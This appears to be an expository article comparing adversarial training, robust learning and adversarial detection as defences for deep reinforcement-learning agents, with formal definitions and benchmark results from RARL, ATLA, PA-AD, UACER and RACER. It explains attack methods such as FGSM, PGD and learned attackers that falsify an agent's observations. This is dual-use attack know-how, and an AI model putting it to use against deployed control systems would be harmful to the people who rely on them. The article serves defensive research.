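# Adversarial training, robust learning and adversarial detection as defences for reinforcement-learning agents: a comparison

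## How can a reinforcement-learning agent be attacked, and what are the three families of defence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build champion-level players of Go and Dota 2, and engineers are trying it on robots, road vehicles and power grids. In most current systems a neural network picks the actions, and a change to a neural network's input too small for a person to notice can flip its output. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) dates the discovery that agents share this weakness to 2017, when Behzadan and Munir, and then Huang and colleagues, made game-playing agents fail by altering what they observed. Later work found other ways to attack agents and produced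 many defences, which researchers usually sort into adversarial training, robust learning and adversarial detection.

### The decision problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that reads its position from GPS and has to reach a destination without hitting a wall. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which includes the car's position and speed. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a steering angle. It then receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop formally, using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state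 and action.

The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Suppose the car loses 1 point per step, gains 100 on arrival and loses 100 if it hits the wall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arrival 50 steps ahead adds about 60 points to the current return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. If the car is heading for the wall, the value of its state is low well before any collision. The function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Many agents choose the action with the highest $Q$.

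The agent usually has only an observation from its sensors rather than the state itself. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* that the two can differ even without an attacker, because sensors are imprecise. An attacker can make this difference as harmful as possible.

### Where, when and with what knowledge

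| Point of attack | What the attacker does to the car | When |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Shifts the GPS reading by two metres | Training or deployment |
| Actions | Makes the wheels turn further than the policy commanded | Training or deployment |
| Environment dynamics | Alters the road's friction or the speed of surrounding traffic | Training or deployment |
| Another player | Drives a second car, within the rules, so that the first one fails | Deployment |
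| Rewards or training data | Pays the agent for swerving while it learns | Training |
| The network itself | Edits the network's parameters, or copies them to prepare other attacks | Training or deployment |

Most of the research concerns attacks on observations, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Schott and colleagues explain that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's action. A car that steers the same way at both the true and the false position suffers no harm. A change to the dynamics, by contrast, moves the car whatever action the policy outputs. Reward attacks work only during training, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward. Corrupted training can also leave a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The second driver in the table is an adversarial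 policy, another player trained to use legal actions to make the victim fail.

A white-box attacker knows the agent's network and parameters, and so can calculate which change to the input does the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. It can probe the agent repeatedly, but Schott and colleagues report that most methods of this kind need hundreds to thousands of queries per perturbation. It can also train a substitute network and use attacks built against that network on the agent. These attacks often work. Wu and colleagues describe experiments in strategy games where attacks built for one learning algorithm, DQN, kept much of their effect against agents trained with two others. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore weak protection, and researchers tend to test defences in the white-box setting, where the attacker is strongest.

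### The attack budget and the state-adversarial MDP

An attacker who could replace the GPS reading with anything at all would leave the agent with nothing to act on. Studies therefore impose an attack budget, $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to each component of the observation at one time step. Around a true state $s$ the permitted observations are

$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every component } i\}$$

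If the car is at (10, 40) in metres and $\varepsilon = 2$, the attacker can report any position whose first coordinate is between 8 and 12 and whose second is between 38 and 42. If the observation is an image, its components are pixel values, and $\varepsilon$ is usually small enough that the image looks unchanged.

The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of steps the attacker can alter, and it covers only one kind of change. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, note that semantic changes, including those made with image-generating diffusion models, can fall outside $B_\varepsilon$. Results about $B_\varepsilon$ don't apply to such changes.

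Zhang and colleagues formalised this set-up as the state-adversarial MDP, which adds to the ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each state $s$. An attacker $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. The environment then transitions from the true state $s$. The car therefore steers as if it were at the false position, but its true position determines whether it hits the wall.

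Two older models only partly describe attacks on an agent's observations. A partially observable MDP separates observations from states, but it draws observations from fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker picks the worst one available. A robust MDP assumes the worst case for transition probabilities, but the agent still observes the true state.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest permitted attacker satisfies

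$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\bigr]$$

The bracket is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The sums average this over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to, and the minimum means that the attacker chooses the observation that makes this average lowest. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the true worst-case value. So the worst case is well defined for any policy, and in small problems one can compute it exactly.

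Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. In a state-adversarial MDP, a randomising policy can do better than every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state, so protecting one state lowers the value of another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the first point with a three-state world. The policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker misreports the states, because every action it takes is then wrong. A policy that ignores the observation and acts at random still gets some reward. The example is artificial, but it shows that a policy that is optimal without an attacker may not be robust to one.

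### From a one-line attack to an attacker that learns

The simplest attack on observations is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2014. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a software library for testing attacks and defences, write it for an agent as

$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta, o)\bigr)$$

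Here $o$ is the true observation, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's output moves away from the action it would otherwise favour. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_o \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering that component of the observation increases the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so the attack changes every component by the full budget $\varepsilon$. With a gradient of (0.3, −7) and $\varepsilon = 2$, the car's reported position shifts by (+2, −2). The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger variant, takes many small steps of the same kind and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Mohan and colleagues use ten steps by default.

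FGSM perturbs an observation to change the agent's current action, whether or not that change reduces its later reward. It is also usually static, meaning that the method is fixed regardless of any defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, for instance by looking for perturbations that mislead the policy without triggering a detector.

A learned attacker is trained to minimise the victim's return directly. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that once the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces its own MDP. Its state is the true state, its action is a false observation within the budget, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the attacker, which can learn to choose a false observation that seems harmless at the time but leads to a collision twenty steps later.

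The literature often blurs the distinction between "learned" and "adaptive" attacks. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, calls three standard attacks (Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD) adaptive, then in the next sentence describes them as learned because each needs training before use. The difference is slight for a defence that sits entirely in the network's parameters, since training against the victim already means training against the defence. It matters a good deal when part of the defence, such as a detector, is outside the network. If a learned attacker was trained against the policy alone, catching it is an easy test for the detector. An attacker can also be both learned and adaptive. Venkatesh and colleagues test an agent that keeps a running list of the true states consistent with its history, and some of their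 learned attackers can see that list.

The last kind is an attacker that switches or updates its strategy during deployment. The theory above does not cover this case, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's false observation depends only on the current state and that this dependence stays fixed over time. In 2020 they left other cases to future work. The omission matters little against a frozen policy that reacts only to the latest observation, because the attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP, for which a fixed strategy is optimal. An attacker has more reason to change strategy when the agent has memory, or learns or monitors itself during deployment.

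### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to protect

A reinforcement-learning agent has to continue from wherever its last error left it, so errors compound along its trajectory. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding as the difference from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. An image classifier's error on one picture, for example, does not affect the next.

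A small calculation gives the scale. Suppose an attack causes a wrong action with probability 0.05 at each step, independently, in a task of 100 steps. If the task forgives errors, so that each one merely forfeits that step's reward, the agent loses about $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ steps' worth. If a single error is fatal, the agent finishes only when it gets all 100 steps right:

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

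With an error rate of 0.05 per step, the agent completes only 0.6% of episodes in the unforgiving task, although the same defence looks respectable in the forgiving one. Halving the error rate to 0.025 halves the loss in the forgiving task, but raises completion in the unforgiving one only to about 8%. To complete 90% of episodes there, the agent would need an error rate near 0.001, almost fifty times lower than at the start.

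Real tasks lie somewhere between these extremes, and the assumption of independent errors favours the defender, because an attacker can concentrate its effort on particular steps. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) describes a common timing rule that attacks only when the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least favoured actions is large, on the assumption that a strong preference marks an important moment. Li and colleagues found such hand-set thresholds too crude and trained an attacker to choose the moments itself, rewarding it for successful attacks, for attacking seldom and for lowering the victim's total reward. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry an internal model of their environment, likewise notes that attacks on a few selected frames can degrade behaviour over a long horizon. The share of steps on which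 a defence preserves the right action is therefore a poor guide to reliability. A better measure is the agent's return under attack, preferably the strongest attack that can be found.

### The three families

Adversarial training trains the agent on experience gathered while an attacker interferes. A self-driving car, for example, might make thousands of practice drives with a falsified GPS signal. The attacker may be fixed or may learn alongside the agent. Robust learning changes the learning objective or the update rule to account for worst cases or corrupted data, with no live attacker in the training runs. Training might penalise the car's policy for steering differently at two neighbouring positions. Adversarial detection leaves the trained policy unchanged and monitors it in use. The car compares each GPS reading with where its last few steering commands should have taken it, and brakes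 or falls back on an earlier reading when the two disagree.

Li and colleagues state that all defences in reinforcement learning fall into these three families, and they count games between an agent and a trained opponent as adversarial training. Other surveys classify defences differently. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use five classes, adding a game-theoretic one and defensive distillation. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first one's output probabilities, which makes the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Wu and colleagues also use five classes, but replace the game-theoretic one with "competitive training". Zhang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Approaches for Enhancing Security and Resilience in Smart Control*, names the same three families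 in the introduction, then sorts defences by whether they adjust the inputs, the reward function or the network's structure.

Some of this is only labelling, but part of it has a mathematical cause. Wu and colleagues define robust reinforcement learning by the problem

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\pi, \delta)$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\Delta$ the set of permitted disturbances. Schott and colleagues write the same problem, in terms of cost, as the principle behind adversarial training. Both are right. The formula expresses a goal, and one can pursue it by letting an attacker loose in the simulator or by calculating a worst case inside the loss. A classification that goes by the goal will put the two together.

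Ilahi and colleagues define robust learning as protection against attacks during training, but several of the methods they list under it are meant to withstand attacks on observations after training. One of these, ATLA, trains the agent against an attacker that learns at the same time, which most readers would call adversarial training.

A more workable rule is to classify each defence by what it changes: the training experience, the objective or update rule, or the checks at run time. The table shows the result for four methods that the surveys treat differently.

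| Method | What it does | Ilahi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Family by what it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Trains the agent against an opponent that learns to disturb it | Game-theoretic | Competitive training | Adversarial training |
| ARPL | Adds FGSM perturbations to the states the agent meets in training | Robust learning | Robust learning | Adversarial training |
| RADIAL-RL | Adds a loss term that limits the effect of small input changes | Robust learning | Robust learning | Robust learning |
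| Policy distillation | Trains a second network to match the first one's output | Defensive distillation | Defensive distillation | Robust learning |

Some robust-learning methods are borderline cases under this rule because they search for the worst nearby observation at every update, which is close to mounting an attack. They still count as robust learning because the agent never acts on that observation, so the method changes the objective and leaves the agent's experience clean.

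Run-time defences are harder to classify. Mohan and colleagues implement seven, only one of which is called a detector. It flags suspicious observations and replaces them with the last clean one. Most of the others transform every observation without raising an alarm, for example by averaging the latest three. They belong with detection because they also change the observations the agent receives, but they don't detect attacks, so evidence about smoothing shouldn't count as evidence about alarms.

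A single system can also combine defences from more than one family. Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning, which Venkatesh and colleagues examine, uses worst-case reasoning both in the learning update and when choosing actions during use. The first part is robust learning and the second is a run-time safeguard, so readers can infer little about either family from a score for the whole system until someone tests the parts separately.

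## How does adversarial training work, and which attacks does it prepare an agent for?

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where a programmer perturbs each training picture with an attack such as FGSM, keeps the correct label and trains the network on the result. The earliest versions for agents perturbed observations in much the same way.

### Gradient attacks during training

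Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, mainly studied how to attack game-playing agents, but they also retrained an agent on perturbed frames of Pong and found that it became more resistant. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, perturbed each observation with a set probability while a DQN agent was learning. DQN learns from random samples of past transitions stored in a replay buffer, so the buffer held both perturbed and clean frames. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, this training raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5.

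Pattanaik and colleagues used a stronger attack in 2018. Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q$, and this attack follows the critic's gradient towards the false observation that leads to the worst action:

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\bigl[\hat{s}_k - \eta\, \nabla_{\hat{s}_k} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}_k))\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $\hat{s}_k$ is the false observation after $k$ steps, and $\eta$ is the step size. As in PGD, each step ends with a projection back into $B(s)$. The original formula evaluated the critic at the false state instead of the true one, an error that Zhang and colleagues corrected in 2020.

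They also tested whether training against such attacks worked. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, had a return of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. When the attack was active in half of the training steps, the agent's return was 174 without an attack and 42 with one. When it was active in every step, the returns were 6 and 4. In Pong, an agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 10 on clean frames and −21 against ten-step PGD, which is the lowest possible score and no better than an undefended agent's. The gains of 2017 therefore did not hold against a stronger attack.

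One likely reason is that an agent produces its own training data, whereas a classifier's training pictures and labels stay the same however badly the network performs. A hopper that falls over on its fifth step because of a false reading gathers no experience of hopping, and the agent with a return of 6 seems never to have learned to hop. Such a collapse is avoidable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a Hopper agent against a critic-based attack, and its return without an attack was a respectable 2,755. Under the strongest attack its return still fell to 291, below the 636 of an agent with no defence.

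The training attack may also have optimised the wrong quantity. PPO's critic estimates $V(s)$, the value of being in a state, and not $Q(s,a)$, so the 2020 experiments with PPO searched for the false observation with the lowest $V$. For the car, that might be a position right beside the wall. The agent would respond by steering away from the wall, which could be harmless at its true position. An agent can therefore train on thousands of these perturbations without encountering the ones that would cause it to take harmful actions.

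Finally, false observations hide information. Under a fixed attacker, the same reading can come from several true states, and a policy that reacts only to the latest reading can't tell them apart. For Atari games, the 2021 paper instead attributes the vulnerability to the network's sensitivity to small changes in the image, which a penalty in the training objective reduces more directly. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) concludes that the early schemes give some robustness but don't guarantee that the policy's performance under attack improves.

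### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) addressed a different problem in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Policies trained in a simulator often fail on a real robot because its friction and masses differ from the simulated ones. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that these differences act like extra forces. For instance, higher friction resembles a force at the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force up to a certain size should also withstand these differences.

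Their method, RARL, trains a second policy to choose the forces. This adversary pushes on the foot of Hopper, on both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, and on the torso and feet of HalfCheetah, a running robot. It can have powers that the agent lacks, because the fight takes place in a simulator. At each step the agent observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, while the adversary observes the same state and picks a force $f_t$. The next state depends on both. The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes this a zero-sum game:

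$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad f_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ should do as well as possible against the adversary $\nu$ that hurts it most. In theory the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, since both orders lead to the same equilibrium value. Computing that equilibrium exactly is far too expensive for a robot, so RARL approximates it by alternating:

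1. Freeze the adversary, run both policies in the simulator, and update the agent to raise its return. Repeat this a set number of times.
2. Freeze the agent, gather new runs, and update the adversary to lower the agent's return, again a set number of times.
3. Go back to the first step until the policies settle.

In RARL, the largest force the adversary can apply serves as the attack budget. If that limit is zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising it lets the adversary steer training towards a worse fraction of possible runs, which is the purpose of the method. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always knock the robot over, and the robot learns nothing.

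Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On four tasks, RARL's average return was higher than that of the same learning algorithm without an adversary, even in tests with no disturbance. This differs sharply from the Hopper results above, perhaps partly because RARL's agent always observes the true state. When a push moves the robot, the agent can observe the movement and correct for it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP when a fixed adversary applies forces, but a partially observable one when a fixed attacker alters its observations. RARL therefore prepares an agent for physical disturbances and changed dynamics, but gives it no practice with false observations.

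### The attacker's decision problem

Applying the same idea to observations requires an adversary that learns which false readings do lasting damage. Such an adversary faces the MDP introduced earlier for learned attackers, and one can derive it from the victim's. If the adversary reports $\hat{s}$ when the true state is $s$, the victim, whose policy $\pi$ is fixed, takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$, so the chance of reaching $s'$ is

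$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The attacker's reward is minus the victim's. Several actions might have led from $s$ to $s'$, so the formula averages over them, weighting each by how likely it is to have caused the transition:

$$\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s') = -\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s,a)}$$

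If $W(s)$ is the most the attacker can earn from state $s$, the usual equation for an optimal policy gives

$$W(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s})\bigl[\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') + \gamma W(s')\bigr]$$

Multiplying $\hat{p}$ by $\hat{R}$ cancels the denominator. Substituting $W = -\tilde{V}$ then turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the equation for worst-case value in a state-adversarial MDP. So an attacker that solves its own MDP perfectly finds the worst-case attack on the victim.

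Training an attacker on this MDP is now usually called SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues implemented it in 2021 with a neural network that takes in the true state and outputs a change $\Delta$. The program adds $\Delta$ to the state, clips the result to the budget, shows it to the victim, and stores the negative of the reward that follows. PPO then improves the attacker. The procedure must run the victim many times but doesn't need its gradients.

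SA-RL is a much stronger attack than older ones. An ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah had a return of 7,117 without an attack and 5,761 under the critic-based attack. Robust Sarsa, which trains a new critic for the frozen victim and follows its gradient, reduced the return to 489. SA-RL reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards. Agents trained against the critic-based attack were therefore trained against an attack that lowered the ordinary agent's return by only about a fifth.

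The same paper shows that an agent can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, an agent with an exact table of values walks straight to its goal. An attacker that can misreport the agent's position by one cell makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. The table contains no approximation error, so the fault is in the policy itself, as in the three-state world described earlier.

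### Alternating training with a learned adversary

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent and this attacker in turn. In the first half of each round, the attacker is frozen while the agent plays a batch of episodes on falsified observations and is then updated with PPO. In the second half, the agent is frozen while the attacker plays a batch, receives a reward of $-r_t$ at each step, and is then updated with PPO. Zhang and colleagues updated each once per round. They also trained the agent's critic on the false observations, because giving it the true states made the results worse.

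They also gave some agents a memory in the form of an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Memory helps with the hidden information described above, because an agent that remembers where it was and what it did can often work out that its latest reading is impossible. In the grid world, a controller with only eight memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect.

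For each method, the table shows results for the median agent from 21 training runs. The first number in each cell is the return without an attack. The second is the lowest return under six types of attack, including 100 to 200 separately trained SA-RL attackers per agent.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
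| Critic-based attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Ordinary PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

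Training against a learned attacker clearly protects an agent better than training against a critic-based one. Memory helps too, but mostly in combination with ATLA. On HalfCheetah, an agent with memory and no adversarial training did worse under attack than one without memory. The results on Ant, a four-legged robot whose observations have 111 components, show the method's limits. ATLA with memory kept only 716 of its 5,612 points there, and most of the protection came from the added penalty, which is a robust-learning technique. An agent trained with such a penalty and no adversary had a worst-case return of 2,511 on Ant. In the paper's results, that penalty-only agent also beat ATLA without memory on Hopper (1,076 against 976) and Walker2d (2,908 against 2,213), although the paper's text says the reverse. Only the versions of ATLA with memory beat it on those two tasks.

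### PA-AD and PA-ATLA

SA-RL struggles when observations are large because its output has as many components as the observation. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, it must learn to choose 7,056 numbers at every step. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found a way to shrink the search. A false observation does harm only by changing the victim's action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker can plan in terms of actions first and work out the pixels afterwards.

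The PA-AD attack has two parts, a "director" and an "actor". The director is a learned policy that observes the true state and proposes a direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities, for example towards "left" and away from "fire". The actor, which involves no learning, then searches within the budget for the perturbation that pushes the victim furthest in that direction. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so over many episodes it learns which pushes do the most harm in the long run.

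If the car is approaching a junction, the director might learn that a slight pull to the left now leads to a dead end later. It doesn't need to work out which GPS error produces the pull, because the actor can calculate that from the victim's gradients. SA-RL has to learn both by trial and error from the same sparse reward.

In principle, dividing the attack between a director and an actor doesn't weaken it. Sun and colleagues proved that, among all the policies an attacker can induce within its budget, at least one of the most harmful lies on the outer boundary, as far from the original policy as the budget allows in some direction. An attacker that always goes to the boundary therefore only has to find the right direction. The proof assumes that the actor reaches the boundary, but with a neural network a gradient search may stop short of it. PA-AD also needs white-box access to the victim,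 which SA-RL does not.

The developer owns the agent, so white-box access is readily available for training. PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD in place of SA-RL. It alternates between updating the director with the agent frozen and updating the agent, with the director frozen, on the perturbations that the actor produces. Sun and colleagues reported that PA-ATLA gave the best robustness then known on many tasks. Its advantage should be greatest for agents that observe images and much smaller on Hopper, where the observation has only 11 components and the action has three.

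### Fitting to the training adversary

An agent can learn to beat one particular adversary without becoming robust. Pinto and colleagues trained the adversary for this reason, since an agent could learn how a fixed one behaves. In the 2021 results, a Hopper agent trained against the critic-based attack had a return of 2,681 under that attack, almost its full clean return, but only 291 under SA-RL, a weakness that testing against the training attack alone would have missed.

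Learned adversaries reduce this problem but don't remove it. The strongest attack on the memoryless ATLA agent for HalfCheetah was Robust Sarsa, which reduced its return to 2,170, compared with 2,709 for the best SA-RL attacker. The same was true of the ATLA agent with memory on Walker2d (3,219 against 3,463). ATLA agents train against SA-RL, so they may have become better at resisting it than at resisting attacks in general. SA-RL attackers may also be harder to train when the agent has fewer obvious weaknesses. In both cases, testing only against SA-RL would have overstated the agent's worst-case return. Similarly, newly trained opponents beat Go-playing programs that developers had retrained against earlier opponents.

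### Unstable alternation

When the agent and the adversary both learn, neither has a fixed target. Suppose the Walker2d robot learns to lean left because the adversary pushes from the left. The adversary switches to the right, the robot learns to lean right, and the adversary switches back. Each update improves on the last against the current opponent, but the pair can keep repeating the same strategies. ATLA's training records show swings of this kind. For the version with memory and the penalty, the clean Hopper return fell from 3,440 a fifth of the way through training to 1,161 at two fifths. Its return under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 3,181 at four fifths to 2,244 at the end, so the final agent was less robust to that attack than an earlier one.

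Training can also fail if the adversary wins too easily. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several versions of the two-player game on simulated vehicles. RARL did badly on safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. The successful version averaged over past strategies and gave the adversary an extra reward so that its goal was no longer the exact opposite of the driver's.

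Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) also gave up the zero-sum game in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. They argue that the zero-sum game makes agents too cautious and training unstable, and that the two players shouldn't be treated as moving simultaneously, because in deployment the agent commits first and the disturbance comes afterwards. In their version, the agent's update accounts for how the adversary will respond, and the adversary looks for conditions that are hard but still solvable. They report steadier training on robot control and highway merging.

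Two recent methods from one group at Tsinghua University keep the RARL game and change how the players learn from it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, start from the critics. An adversary that keeps changing makes the critic's estimates jump about, and the policy follows them. The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, to avoid overrating actions. Under attack the critics disagree more, so the lower one is often much too low, and the agent neglects actions that would have worked. UACER trains five critics with different starting weights and activation functions, and combines their estimates as

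$$Q_E = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\, \sigma_Q, \qquad \beta(n) = 0.85\, e^{-3n/N} + 0.15$$

where $\mu_Q$ is the critics' average, $\sigma_Q$ their standard deviation, and $n$ the current round out of $N$. The weight $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19. Early on, the agent favours actions about which the critics disagree and so explores them. Later it relies mainly on the average. Removing this weighting did more harm than removing the ensemble or the differences between its members. The paper also says that UACER inherits a guarantee of reaching equilibrium from RARL and its successors, which is hard to square with its own account of RARL failing to converge even in simple linear problems.

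RACER, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, keeps two critics and adds a small penalty when they disagree. It also restrains the adversary. In place of $-r$, the adversary receives

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\bigl(r + R(s)\bigr)$$

where $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to failing. For a walking robot, it grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2 or leans too far from upright. The adversary loses reward whenever the robot is in such a state, so it eases off when the robot is about to fall and pushes harder when it is steady. Someone has to choose the danger signs and their thresholds for each robot, which is easy for a walker and might not be for a power grid.

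Both papers test the finished agent by freezing it and training an adversary against it. This is a fair check for overfitting, because the agent can no longer respond to what the adversary learns. The two tasks that the papers share give these returns:

| Training | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
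| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

RACER and UACER both build on QARL, a 2024 method that starts with an adversary that often makes mistakes and gradually makes it more rational. The RACER paper does not compare RACER with UACER, but both papers report the same figures for RARL and QARL, so their set-ups appear to match. If they do, the older UACER is well ahead of RACER on Walker-Run and level with it on Cheetah-Run. One paper describes the ± on those shared figures, which come from five runs, as a standard error and the other as a standard deviation.

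UACER's largest gains came on harder tasks. On Hopper-Hop it reached 97, where no other method passed 16, and on a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards it reached 335, against 111 for QARL. But it didn't steady training on every task. On Cheetah-Run, its average drop between successive evaluations was 7.7%, compared with 4.5% for SAC with no adversary. RACER's other two results are less convincing. On Hopper-Stand it averaged 190 with a spread of 191, and on Cartpole-Balance it scored 498.5, the same as every other method that had learned the task. The effect of its critic penalty is also erratic. With ten times the chosen penalty weight, agents on all four tasks were less robust to changed masses and friction than with no penalty, but a hundred times the chosen weight made them more robust again. With five runs per setting, some of this is probably noise.

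Neither paper describes a search over a hundred or more attackers like the one used for ATLA, so a more thorough search might find an attacker that lowers these returns. Both adversaries apply forces to the robot, so high returns against them are only weak evidence of how an agent would perform when its sensors are under attack.

### Cost

Adversarial training takes more computation and tuning because the adversary must also learn. ATLA trained its agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues found that training PPO for longer did not make it more robust. The adversary has its own learning rates and exploration settings to tune, and results vary so much between runs that Zhang and colleagues trained each agent 21 times. UACER uses ten critics, five for each player, while SAC normally uses two. Running them in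 parallel avoids most of the extra time but not the extra computation. Wu and colleagues found that using more than five critics per player brought little further benefit and sometimes lowered the return.

Adversarial training can also lower an agent's performance when it isn't under attack. On HalfCheetah, ATLA with memory had a clean return 1,351 points lower than ordinary PPO. Much of that drop came from the memory network, which scored 5,609 when trained without an adversary. RARL's higher clean returns show that the loss isn't inevitable.

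### Attacks through another channel

All these agents practise against one kind of interference. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, studied an attack that combines two, using teams of three or six simulated predators that cooperate to catch prey. At each time step, the attack picks some of the predators and perturbs their observations by up to 0.02, using 20 gradient steps. It then perturbs the actions they choose in response by up to 0.05, using another 20 gradient steps. Both stages aim for a low critic estimate and an action far from the one the agent would otherwise have taken.

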